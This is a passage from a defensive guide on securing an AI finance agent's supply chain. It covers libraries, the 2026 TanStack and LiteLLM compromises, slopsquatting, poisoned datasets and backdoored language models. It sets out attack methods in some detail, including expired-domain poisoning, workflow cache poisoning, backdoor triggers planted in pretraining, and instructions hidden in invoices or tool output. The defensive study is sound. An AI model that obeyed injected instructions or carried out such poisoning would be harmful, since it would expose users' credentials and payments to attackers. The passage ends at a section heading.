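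The questions still apply to the other department's server, though teams may be tempted to skip them because it is inside the company. NIST's catalogue counts systems run by other parts of the same organisation as external, with an exception where existing agreements govern the relationship. NIST also defines an external provider as a different organisation from the one that operates or acquires the system, so it is unclear whether SA-9 strictly applies. The trust decision doesn't depend on the answer. If the department can change the server without the finance systems team's approval, the server counts as outside at first. The checks may take little effort, since a colleague can give notice of changes and share logs more readily than a supplier would. If the finance systems team gets a veto over new versions, it can treat the versions it has approved as inside.

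Outsiders can influence the code an agent writes, even though a rule based on origin would put that code inside because it has no outside author. The agent's prompt may include an invoice from a stranger, for example, and an instruction hidden in the invoice could end up as a line of code. The team also has no stable version to approve, because the agent may write something different next time. The team should run such code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without passwords or open network access, and give the agent a set of approved packages so that it doesn't have to download any. If an engineer reviews and saves a useful script that the agent wrote, the saved copy can go inside like other in-house code.

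The company can treat its memory database as inside the system and the web pages saved in it as outside. A hash can show that an entry hasn't changed since the agent saved it, but not whether the entry was malicious to begin with. Each entry should therefore have a label recording its source, and a summary should keep the label of the least trusted source that went into it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions. Relying on the model to do this is less safe than having ordinary software act on the label, for instance by switching off the payment tools whenever a prompt contains web text.

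A vendor's complete agent combines the vendor's model, prompts, libraries and tools. NIST conservatively assumes that a compound component is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part, and a customer who cannot see the parts has little evidence for assuming anything better. The whole product therefore belongs outside, even if it runs on the customer's own servers, inside the system boundary, and the vendor updates it automatically. The vendor's honesty does not change this, because the agent also reads emails and web pages that other people wrote. The customer mainly controls which accounts to connect, what data to share and which actions need a person's approval.

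### Does zero trust make the line obsolete?

Zero trust is an approach to security in which nothing gains access merely because of its place on the network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* assumes that an attacker is already present and that a company's own environment is no more trustworthy than anyone else's. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) replaces reliance on perimeter defences with continuous authentication and authorisation of every user, device and application. On this view, labelling components as inside or outside adds nothing if the system checks every request anyway, and it helps the attacker if people treat "inside" as a reason to skip a check.

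This is a decisive objection to any boundary that exempts insiders from checks. But checking every request doesn't show which code is making it. The PDF library in the agent's process, for example, can read a password without sending a request. If it then contacts another service with that password, the service receives the agent's valid identity. Someone has to decide whether the library may share that identity, which amounts to deciding whether it is inside. NIST itself writes of shrinking the zones of implicit trust, and expects most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences.

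An authenticated tool with permission to answer can still return text that contains a hostile instruction. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends placing a proxy between the agent and its tools to authorise every action. It also recommends inspecting content before the agent reads it, but acknowledges that inspection will not always work. Zero trust is therefore a good way to enforce the boundary for actions, but the team still has to identify which text comes from outside. The reply to the objection holds as long as "inside" means "admitted for this use, with these permissions".

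### Is in-house code really safer?

The default rule initially places a public PDF library outside the system, even if specialists have tested it and repaired its flaws for ten years. Yet the rule appears to immediately admit a PDF reader that an engineer wrote in an afternoon and nobody reviewed. If teams rewrite good libraries to avoid the paperwork, the rule will make their systems less secure. NIST's principle of trusted components also counts against judging by origin, because it requires a component to be as trustworthy as the functions that depend on it demand, whoever wrote it.

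A library's quality is separate from who controls it. Ten years of review provide evidence about the versions that people reviewed, but not about who will be able to publish the next one. Popularity alone does not show that anyone has read the code. Treating a library as outside the system at first is not a judgement on its quality, and a strong public record is a good reason to admit a pinned copy quickly.

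The objection still exposes a weakness in the default. In-house code fails the question about unapproved changes if one engineer can alter it without a second person's approval. Even if it passes, the team needs evidence that it works safely before treating it as inside, and the more authority the code has, the more evidence the team needs. On that evidence, the pinned library may well go inside before the in-house reader does.

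### Can anyone afford it?

If an agent uses 200 libraries and each has a new release every two months, a team that reviews every release has 1,200 reviews to do a year, plus any reviews of prompts, skills and tool descriptions. Few companies have the staff for this. Overloaded reviewers will approve changes without reading them, or postpone updates and leave known flaws in place. A less demanding rule may work better if people follow it.

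Part of this cost comes from treating "outside" as a demand for a full review. A component can stay outside indefinitely if it has little reach and the system checks what it returns. NIST recommends having as few trusted components as possible, precisely because trusted components cost more to build and analyse. It also says that a high level of rigour may add unnecessary cost where a system needs little trustworthiness. However, isolation costs engineering time too, so the objection succeeds against uniform treatment. A team has to grade its effort by what an attacker would gain, for example like this:

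| What an attacker could do by controlling the component | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Read or change only public or disposable data | Automatic hash and vulnerability checks; automatic updates after a short delay |
| Read confidential data, or put text into the agent's prompt | Separate process and limited network access; a person reviews major changes |
| Move money, change permissions or use the agent's own credentials | A person reviews every version the team adopts; short-lived credentials; human approval for high-impact actions |

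Every library in the agent's own process belongs in the last row, however trivial its job, because it can use the agent's credentials. Moving libraries into a process that holds no credentials will therefore often save more time than reviewing them faster.

If a component has wide reach and the company can neither examine nor confine it, grading does not help, and the company has to either take the sensitive permission away from the agent or do without the component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out giving the finance agent access to the payments mailbox.

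## Third-party libraries that run with the agent's own permissions

Libraries are the hardest components to keep outside the trust boundary. Other people control their releases, but an imported library, such as the one that reads PDF invoices, runs in the agent's own process. In Python and JavaScript, it has the same permissions as the program that imports it. It can therefore read the prompt in memory and copy the environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program and often include passwords and API keys.

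Under the default rule, a third-party library that runs with the agent's own permissions starts outside the system. To make that true in practice, a team has to control which versions reach the agent, restrict what the library's code can access, or preferably both.

### When a library's code runs

A library can do harm before the agent uses it, because package managers may run scripts while installing it. An attacker used such a script in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the altered packages listed an extra optional dependency. When npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, installed this dependency, its script ran the malware and then failed by design. Because npm discards optional dependencies that fail to install, the dependency left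 no trace in the folder of installed packages.

Install-time code runs with the permissions of whoever installs the package, which may be a developer or a build server. The finance agent's build server might hold the company's software publishing key, which the agent never receives. A team therefore has to work out what a library can access separately for each machine that installs it. OSV suggests having npm skip install scripts as a temporary measure, but malicious code can also run after installation.

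A library's import-time code runs with the agent's permissions when the program loads the library. In Python, a .pth file in the folder of installed packages can also run code every time Python starts, even if the program never imports the library that the file came with. Deleting an unused import from the agent's source code does not prevent this while the package is still installed.

### How small risks add up

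The agent's developers chose its direct dependencies, but these usually bring in many transitive dependencies that run with the same permissions. The PDF library's image decoder, which perhaps nobody at the company has heard of, can read the payments mailbox token as easily as the PDF library can.

Suppose an agent uses *n* packages, and each has the same chance *p* of being compromised within a year, independently of the others. The chance that none is compromised is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 packages and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, this is about 26%.

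| Packages | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. It is also unrealistic to assume that packages are compromised independently. In the TanStack attack, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared within about six minutes, because one project published them all. If the 300 packages came from 30 projects with ten packages each, and each project's packages were always compromised together, the chance of at least one compromise would drop from 26% to 3%, but each incident would involve ten malicious packages.

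The formula also counts compromised packages, but an agent is affected only if someone installs the malicious version while it is available. If that version is online for two and a half hours, a build that runs once a week at a random time has about a 1.5% chance of picking it up. A tool that fetches the newest version at every start has a much higher chance. A team that can't remove any libraries can therefore still reduce its risk by installing new versions less often.

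### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers in the same way, which makes it common in agent software. It usually gets 15 to 20 million installations a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code in one of its gateway server's files. Version 1.82.8 had the same code plus a .pth file, so it ran whenever Python started. The attacker had bypassed the project's release process, and the source repository had no matching release.

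The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), cloud credentials and database passwords. It encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, which looks official but does not belong to the project. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the malware tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every machine.

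FutureSearch, which builds AI research tools, was the first to report the attack to PyPI. According to its timeline (FutureSearch, 2026), version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM was uploaded at 10:52 UTC. Six minutes later, the coding tool Cursor started an MCP plugin on an engineer's laptop. The plugin depended on LiteLLM and fetched the new version. Because of a bug in the malware, the .pth file started another Python process, which ran the file again, and this repeated until the laptop froze. The engineer investigated with Claude Code and found the cause. Without the bug, the discovery might have taken much longer.

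LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it runs the registry. For investigations, LiteLLM uses a wider window and says anyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's CEO and CTO, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to Trivy, a third-party security scanner in the company's build pipeline. They believe a compromised version of Trivy ran there because nobody had pinned it. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived publishing credentials. Trivy therefore ran with credentials it did not need, and LiteLLM passed the same problem on to its users.

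Systems with pinned versions, including LiteLLM's official container image, avoided the malware. PyPI estimates from download counts that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version rules that allowed the compromised releases. A team could therefore have received the malware through one of these packages without choosing LiteLLM itself.

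### Controlling which versions get in

PyPI recommends a lockfile that includes the hash of every package file, so the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The output of `pip freeze` is not enough, because it lists only names and versions. The lockfile has to cover transitive dependencies, and the team should lock its build tools as well, since an unlocked scanner was LiteLLM's weak point. But if someone refreshes the lockfile while a malicious release is online, every later installation will include the malware. A locked version also receives no security fixes until someone updates it.

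An internal mirror is a package server that the company runs. If the company's machines can install only from the mirror, a new release cannot reach an agent until it is copied there. Many mirrors, however, automatically fetch any requested package from the public registry and keep a copy. Such a mirror will pass on a new malicious release, and may keep supplying it after the registry has removed it. FutureSearch told affected users to clear their package caches for a similar reason.

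A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, a package compromised in the same campaign that PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes. But waiting helps only if someone else finds the malware during the wait, and malware that does nothing for a month may well go unnoticed.

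Waiting also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with vulnerability scanning, and notes that two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip it for security updates by default. An agent that can run commands can also override the waiting period, because both pip and uv, another Python installer, allow this on the command line. Enforcing the wait on the mirror is safer because the agent can't change it there.

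### What build provenance proves

Build provenance is evidence of how a package was built. The build platform issues an attestation, a signed statement that names the source repository, the platform and the workflow (the scripted sequence of build steps). Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open standard that grades such evidence. Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance (SLSA, 2026). Build Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or access the platform's signing keys.

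Even Level 2 can reveal an upload like the malicious LiteLLM one in March. The attacker had stolen publishing credentials but did not use the project's release workflow, so the files could not have carried a genuine attestation from it. A customer's installer could have rejected them for lacking one, but only if LiteLLM normally published attestations and the installer required them.

The TanStack attack went through the project's own workflow. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, gives the account of StepSecurity, the security company that detected it. Kurmi reported that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and called the malware the first documented npm worm to produce them. A worm spreads by itself, in this case by stealing maintainers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their other packages. The attack on TanStack had three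 steps:

1. The attacker submitted a proposed code change from a separate copy of the repository. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges.
2. This code placed altered files in a cache that the project's workflows shared.
3. The release workflow later loaded those files. They searched the build program's memory for the short-lived token that identified the workflow to npm, and used it to publish the malicious versions.

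The SLSA project agrees that the attestations were valid but says they were only Level 2, because npm's built-in provenance reaches no higher. It argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attacker from poisoning the cache, although it would not have corrected the misconfigured workflow. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its requirements explicitly forbid one build from putting false entries in another build's cache.

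The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and platform, so a customer who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted the packages, regardless of the dispute over levels. An attestation proves which pipeline produced a package and from which repository, but not that the source code is harmless, that the package's dependencies are clean, or that nobody tampered with the build while it ran.

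Other evidence can fill part of this gap. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA points out that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught them within minutes. An independent party can also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines. If builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same file, a poisoned build will produce a different file from the clean one. A rebuild won't reveal malicious code already in the source.

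The identity behind an attestation can also be less reliable than it appears. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, describes research by the vendor Bloom Security on Trusted Publishing, the npm feature that lets a project's workflow publish without a stored password. The feature recognised a repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, so attackers could have attacked more than 1,500 packages without stealing credentials. GitHub released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

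LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March attack. Its release pipeline still published a compromised version, 1.107.0, on October 21, according to Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. Since the release came from the project's own pipeline, a check of its origin would probably have passed. The pipeline also sent the compromised version to the project's container registries, so this time customers could not assume an official image was safe.

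### Confining a library

Because every check on incoming versions can fail, a team also needs to limit what a malicious library could do. For example, the finance agent's PDF library can run in a separate container with no network connection and no credentials, receive one invoice at a time, and return only the supplier, the amount and the due date. The agent's own code can then compare these with the company's purchase records. A compromised library could still return the wrong amount, or hide an instruction for the model in the supplier's name, but it could not read the mailbox token.

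A library moved to a separate process also needs its own restricted account or container, because two processes that run under the same user account can usually open the same files. That account or container should not have administrator rights. Kurmi shows that the TanStack malware used such rights on the build machine to read secrets from another process's memory. The library should also have no write access to the agent's settings. The same malware added itself to the start-up settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so it could keep running after someone had removed the infected package.

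Some libraries need credentials to work. LiteLLM, for example, needs the model providers' keys and a connection to those providers. A team can run it as a separate gateway service so that it can't access the payments mailbox token. But a compromised gateway would still have the model keys, and it could read every prompt and alter the model's replies, including its tool calls. So the team would still need a check on each action the agent proposes.

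If a library has to share a process with credentials, the team can limit what those credentials permit and how long they last. If the finance agent only sends reminders, its token doesn't need permission to read the mailbox. Short lifetimes prevent an attacker from using a stolen credential weeks later, which was possible with LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials. They give little protection against code already running where the credential is. TanStack's publishing token was short-lived, but the attacker used it immediately.

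Limits on outgoing connections make it harder to send stolen data away. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the LiteLLM malware's upload, since no agent had a legitimate reason to contact models.litellm.cloud. Blocking only known bad addresses probably would not have stopped the upload until someone reported the domain. The TanStack malware was harder to block because it used the servers of Session, an encrypted messaging network, and GitHub's API, which many development agents need. Network limits also don't prevent misuse of permitted services. A malicious library in the finance agent's process could send customers new bank details through MailBridge without contacting any unfamiliar address.

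### Packages that a model invents

In all of these cases, a person or another package chose the library. A coding agent can also choose one itself, and its model sometimes generates a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who registers that name can deliver code to anyone whose agent installs it, a technique known as slopsquatting. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, so registering the name is easy.

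In the original study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages these models named did not exist, and the one open-weight model was not much worse than the others. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all responses contained at least one invented name. Newer models may do better or worse.

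If nobody has registered the name, the agent's attempt to install the package fails. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names acquired a package within six months, and that publishing a list of the names did not measurably speed this up. One of the new packages was malware. At least 23 other names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several providers at once.

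An agent that checks whether a package exists before installing it blocks only installs that would have failed anyway, because an attacker's package also exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small models running locally already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov did not count names that were already registered, so the two results are not directly comparable, but both suggest that checking for existence gives little assurance.

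According to Adebayo, Bloom Security found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. These numbers come from the vendor's own customers and exclude transitive dependencies. Even if the figures are several times too high, few teams could review every package by hand.

A mirror that contains only approved packages is the most dependable defence, because an invented name will fail to install even if an attacker has registered it. A waiting period stops packages that are a few hours old, but not one that an attacker registered last year. A lockfile helps only if the agent cannot change it. Otherwise, the agent can add the attacker's package with its correct hash, and later installations will accept it as an approved dependency. A person should therefore approve any change to the lockfile and look closely at package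 names that are new to the project.

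## Public datasets and downloaded models

If a library turns out to be malicious, a team can remove it, install a clean version and restart the agent, though they may also have to replace stolen credentials. Outside data used to train a model is much harder to remove. During training, a program measures how far the model's output for an example is from the desired output, then slightly adjusts many of the model's weights. It adjusts the same weights again for later examples. No part of the finished file corresponds to a single example, so the team can't remove bad data by deleting or replacing part of the file.

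Suppose the finance agent uses a small model that labels each incoming invoice as routine or suspicious. The company made this model by downloading a general language model and fine-tuning it on its own past invoices and a public dataset. If an attacker had planted examples in the public dataset that taught the model to label any invoice containing a certain phrase as routine, the model would keep doing so after the company deleted the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that repairing a model poisoned during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, may require retraining it from scratch.

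A team can therefore check outside data only before it enters the system through training. After that, the team can only test the model and limit what the agent does with the model's output.

### Why a list of web addresses is not a fixed dataset

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Maintainers do this because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. Whoever controls an address decides what it returns, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit this. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image under the old caption. Two teams that download images from the same list a year apart may therefore train on different data.

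The researchers estimated that $60 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. They bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any harmful images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. Separately, they replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, which made a model trained on it misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

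A fixed copy can also contain poisoned data. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles on a predictable schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone vandalises an article just before the snapshot program reaches it, the snapshot keeps the false text permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as bans and limits on how fast one person can edit.

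For datasets distributed as lists of image addresses, they recommended publishing a hash of each image so that users can reject any that have changed. The maintainers of six datasets did so. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash. A 2018 dataset listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, more than half of the original dataset. A company can avoid this loss by saving a complete copy when it first downloads the data, if copyright and privacy law allow it.

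Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Earlier studies measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. This suggested that larger models were safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was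 a phrase that made the model write gibberish.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which more companies can afford than pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

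Gibberish output is much less dangerous than an agent that sends money to an attacker. The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), or whether so few documents could teach an agent to take harmful actions. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty was already getting any documents into the training data. Someone who can guarantee that one web page is included can make that page longer.

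Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's script. In one setup, 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's figure fell to 10.5%.

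These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents. In a single run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a run at the 0.1% rate. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Harmful actions may be much harder to implant than gibberish, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

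Graf and colleagues studied how poison might reach a training set through comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying these gives the share of attempts that would succeed:

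0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. They didn't test this on live websites, where spam protection could lower the rate, and they used only one developer's filters.

They also poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Clean instruction tuning weakened this preference, more so in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they implanted a different kind of behaviour and used different post-training. So it is unclear how well poison persists in the largest models, and a customer should not rely on the supplier's post-training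 to remove it.

### Three risks in a downloaded model

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes data poisoning, backdoors in weights, and the distribution of compromised files as stages of one pipeline. A company that downloads a model inherits any poisoning from the earlier stages and also faces two risks from the download itself.

One risk of downloading a model is that its file may run code. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can store instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer executes when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords, and they will run with the permissions of whatever program loads the model. A safe format, such as safetensors, stores only the weights and some descriptive information, but the model's repository may also include scripts, which could still be malicious.

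Someone may also substitute a different model. Software often downloads models by repository name. An attacker might break into the publisher's account, publish under a lookalike name, or register a name the publisher has given up, if the hosting site allows it. The last method resembles buying an expired domain, because the agent's configuration stays the same while the file behind the name changes.

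A system that uses a downloaded model can inherit a behaviour hidden in the model's weights, such as a backdoor, even if the file comes from the genuine publisher and contains no code. The publisher may not know about the backdoor if it entered through public training data.

| Risk | Hash | Safe file format | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file runs code when loaded | Detects code added after someone recorded the hash | Prevents it in the weights file, but not in accompanying scripts | Finds some malicious code, mostly of known kinds |
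| Someone substitutes another model | Detects it, if the hash came from the genuine file | No help | Helps only if the substitute contains recognisable malware |
| The weights contain a hidden behaviour | Detects only later changes to the weights | No help | No dependable help |

None of the three can reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the publisher released them. Ordinary performance tests may miss it too. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of harmless command-line tasks, so a tester would have had to guess the trigger to expose the backdoor.

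Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check actions before they run, for example with a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a person's approval. For the invoice model, the company could require a person to approve any payment to a new bank account, including when the model labels the invoice routine. This check would work even if nobody knew the model had a backdoor.

### The eight-agency guidance

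The main official guidance on these risks is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published in October 2025. The directorate revised it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It does not list prompts, skills or tool servers as separate components, and the agencies advise readers to look for specific guidance on agents.

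The agencies recommend that data come from trusted sources and be collected by a documented method. A team should keep outside data on an isolated system, scan it there, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. It should then review the data for errors and filter out unwanted content. The agencies also suggest removing or disguising sensitive details, because an attacker may be able to recover training data from a finished model.

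For models, they recommend safe file formats and suppliers that disclose their training data and known limitations. They also advise keeping a registry of the exact versions the organisation has verified, tested and approved. After deployment, they advise continuing to test the models and monitoring their inputs and outputs. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's list of changes, the March revision added the sections on quarantining data and testing performance.

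Two of the agencies' warnings help in judging a supplier's assurances. The first is that a matching hash does not rule out tampering before publication, as with libraries. The second is that malicious model files still get past the security checks on popular sharing sites. A model's presence on such a site is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

Other measures are less certain to work. The agencies suggest training several models on different data and comparing their answers, since a poisoned model may stand out. But a backdoored model will usually agree with the others until its trigger appears, and the agencies acknowledge that the method may cost too much for lower-risk uses. They also say that fine-tuning or pruning a model (removing some of its weights) can help against some poisoning and hidden malware. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly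 weakened a backdoor. But the backdoors that Hu and colleagues implanted survived all of their post-training on clean data, so neither suppliers nor customers should rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

The guidance gives little evidence of how often poisoning happens. The 2025 version cited research that found around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. In the revision, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners replaced this figure with "several organisations". Both versions cite joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning training data, but neither describes a case.

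### Preparing for a bad source

A company that trains or fine-tunes models should save a snapshot of the exact data it uses, with a hash of the whole snapshot and preferably of each file. It should do this before and after cleaning the data, so it can tell whether a bad example came from the source or from its own processing. A link to the dataset's web page is not enough, even if the page shows a version number.

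Next, the team should review a random sample, which works much better for small datasets. If a fraction *q* of the examples is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *m* contains at least one is approximately 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With 250 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, a reviewer who reads 120 has about a 95% chance of seeing one. With the same 250 among 10 million documents, the reviewer would have to read about 120,000 for the same chance.

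Both calculations assume that the reviewer will recognise a poisoned example, which may not be possible. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They say that filtering fails even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison. A clean sample therefore justifies moving on to testing the model, but doesn't show that the dataset is free of poison.

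The team should store public and private data separately and combine them only for a particular training run. It can then drop a bad public source without picking it out of a mixed file, and people who maintain the public data don't need access to customers' invoices. If the team plans to share a model outside the company, it can train that model on public data alone, so nobody can extract customers' details from it.

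Private data may still be untrustworthy. The company's past invoices came from hundreds of suppliers, and the finance agent's logs contain text from anyone who has emailed it. A fine-tuning set built from these logs could include examples that an outsider wrote to manipulate the model. The label on each dataset should record who could have written to it as well as who owns it.

Finally, the company needs a lineage record for each model, listing the base model, dataset snapshots and training code, with their hashes. An SBOM for AI has fields for much of this. The record should also name any model that generated or labelled training data, because a model can pass on a fault through its output. Suppose the company has trained four versions of its invoice model and learns that in May someone planted examples in OpenBills, an imaginary public dataset.

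| Version | Training data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company invoices | Keep |
| 2 | Company invoices, OpenBills snapshot from March | Keep |
| 3 | Company invoices, OpenBills snapshot from June | Retrain |
| 4 | Company invoices, with labels generated by version 3 | Relabel the data and retrain |

The company would have to retrain version 2 as well if it had no dated snapshots. It would probably miss version 4 if it had no record of which model produced the labels, since no OpenBills data went into version 4 directly. The record also shows that the agent can use version 2 until a replacement is ready, provided the company has kept the file. If no clean version exists, people can check the invoices in the meantime.

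Retraining takes less time if the team saves a copy of the model before adding each new data source, because the team can then restart from the copy saved just before the bad source was added. This is a reason to add the least trusted data last, if that order does not harm the model's performance.

### Is this the supplier's problem?

Many companies that deploy agents never train a model. They either use a hosted model, whose weights and training data they cannot examine, or download one that someone else trained. On one view, most of the poisoning risk therefore lies with the supplier, and deployers waste their time worrying about web comments in a pretraining set.

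This is largely right about pretraining. The finance company cannot take a snapshot of a web crawl it never saw, and the model's developer is far better placed to filter one. The company can still use its contract, for which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest terms on audit rights, continuity of service, shared responsibilities and whether the supplier may train on the customer's data. It could also ask the supplier to notify it when a training source proves bad and to commit to a date for replacing the affected model. A small customer on standard terms probably won't get all of this.

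The objection is weaker for fine-tuning. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, the poison was in the data uploaded for fine-tuning, which a customer would normally supply. A company that uploads its agent's logs to a fine-tuning service is responsible for what they contain, even though the provider owns the model and runs the training. Whoever downloads a model also bears the risks of code in the model file and of a substituted repository. The supplier can offer the model in a safe format and publish a hash, but the customer has to choose that format and check the hash.

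A deployer should match its controls to how it uses models. If it only calls a hosted model, it can skip dataset snapshots and sampling and focus on limiting what the agent can do. If it downloads models, it also needs to store its own copies, check them against recorded hashes, and keep a registry of approved versions. Only a company that trains or fine-tunes models needs the full record of datasets and lineage, and for a single small model that record may fit on one page.

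## External tools, skills and retrieved content

A person usually chooses the libraries, datasets and models in an agentic system, and a team can pin their versions before the agent starts. But the agent may choose tools and web pages itself while it works. Suppose a user asks the finance agent to convert an invoice from Swiss francs. The agent might search a directory for a currency tool, connect to the one whose description fits best, and act on the rate it returns. Nobody at the company has approved that tool, and the agent may choose a different one next time.

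Under the default rule, such a runtime dependency starts outside the trust boundary, but it is hard to keep there because some of these dependencies affect the agent as soon as the model reads them.

### How an agent acquires dependencies while it runs

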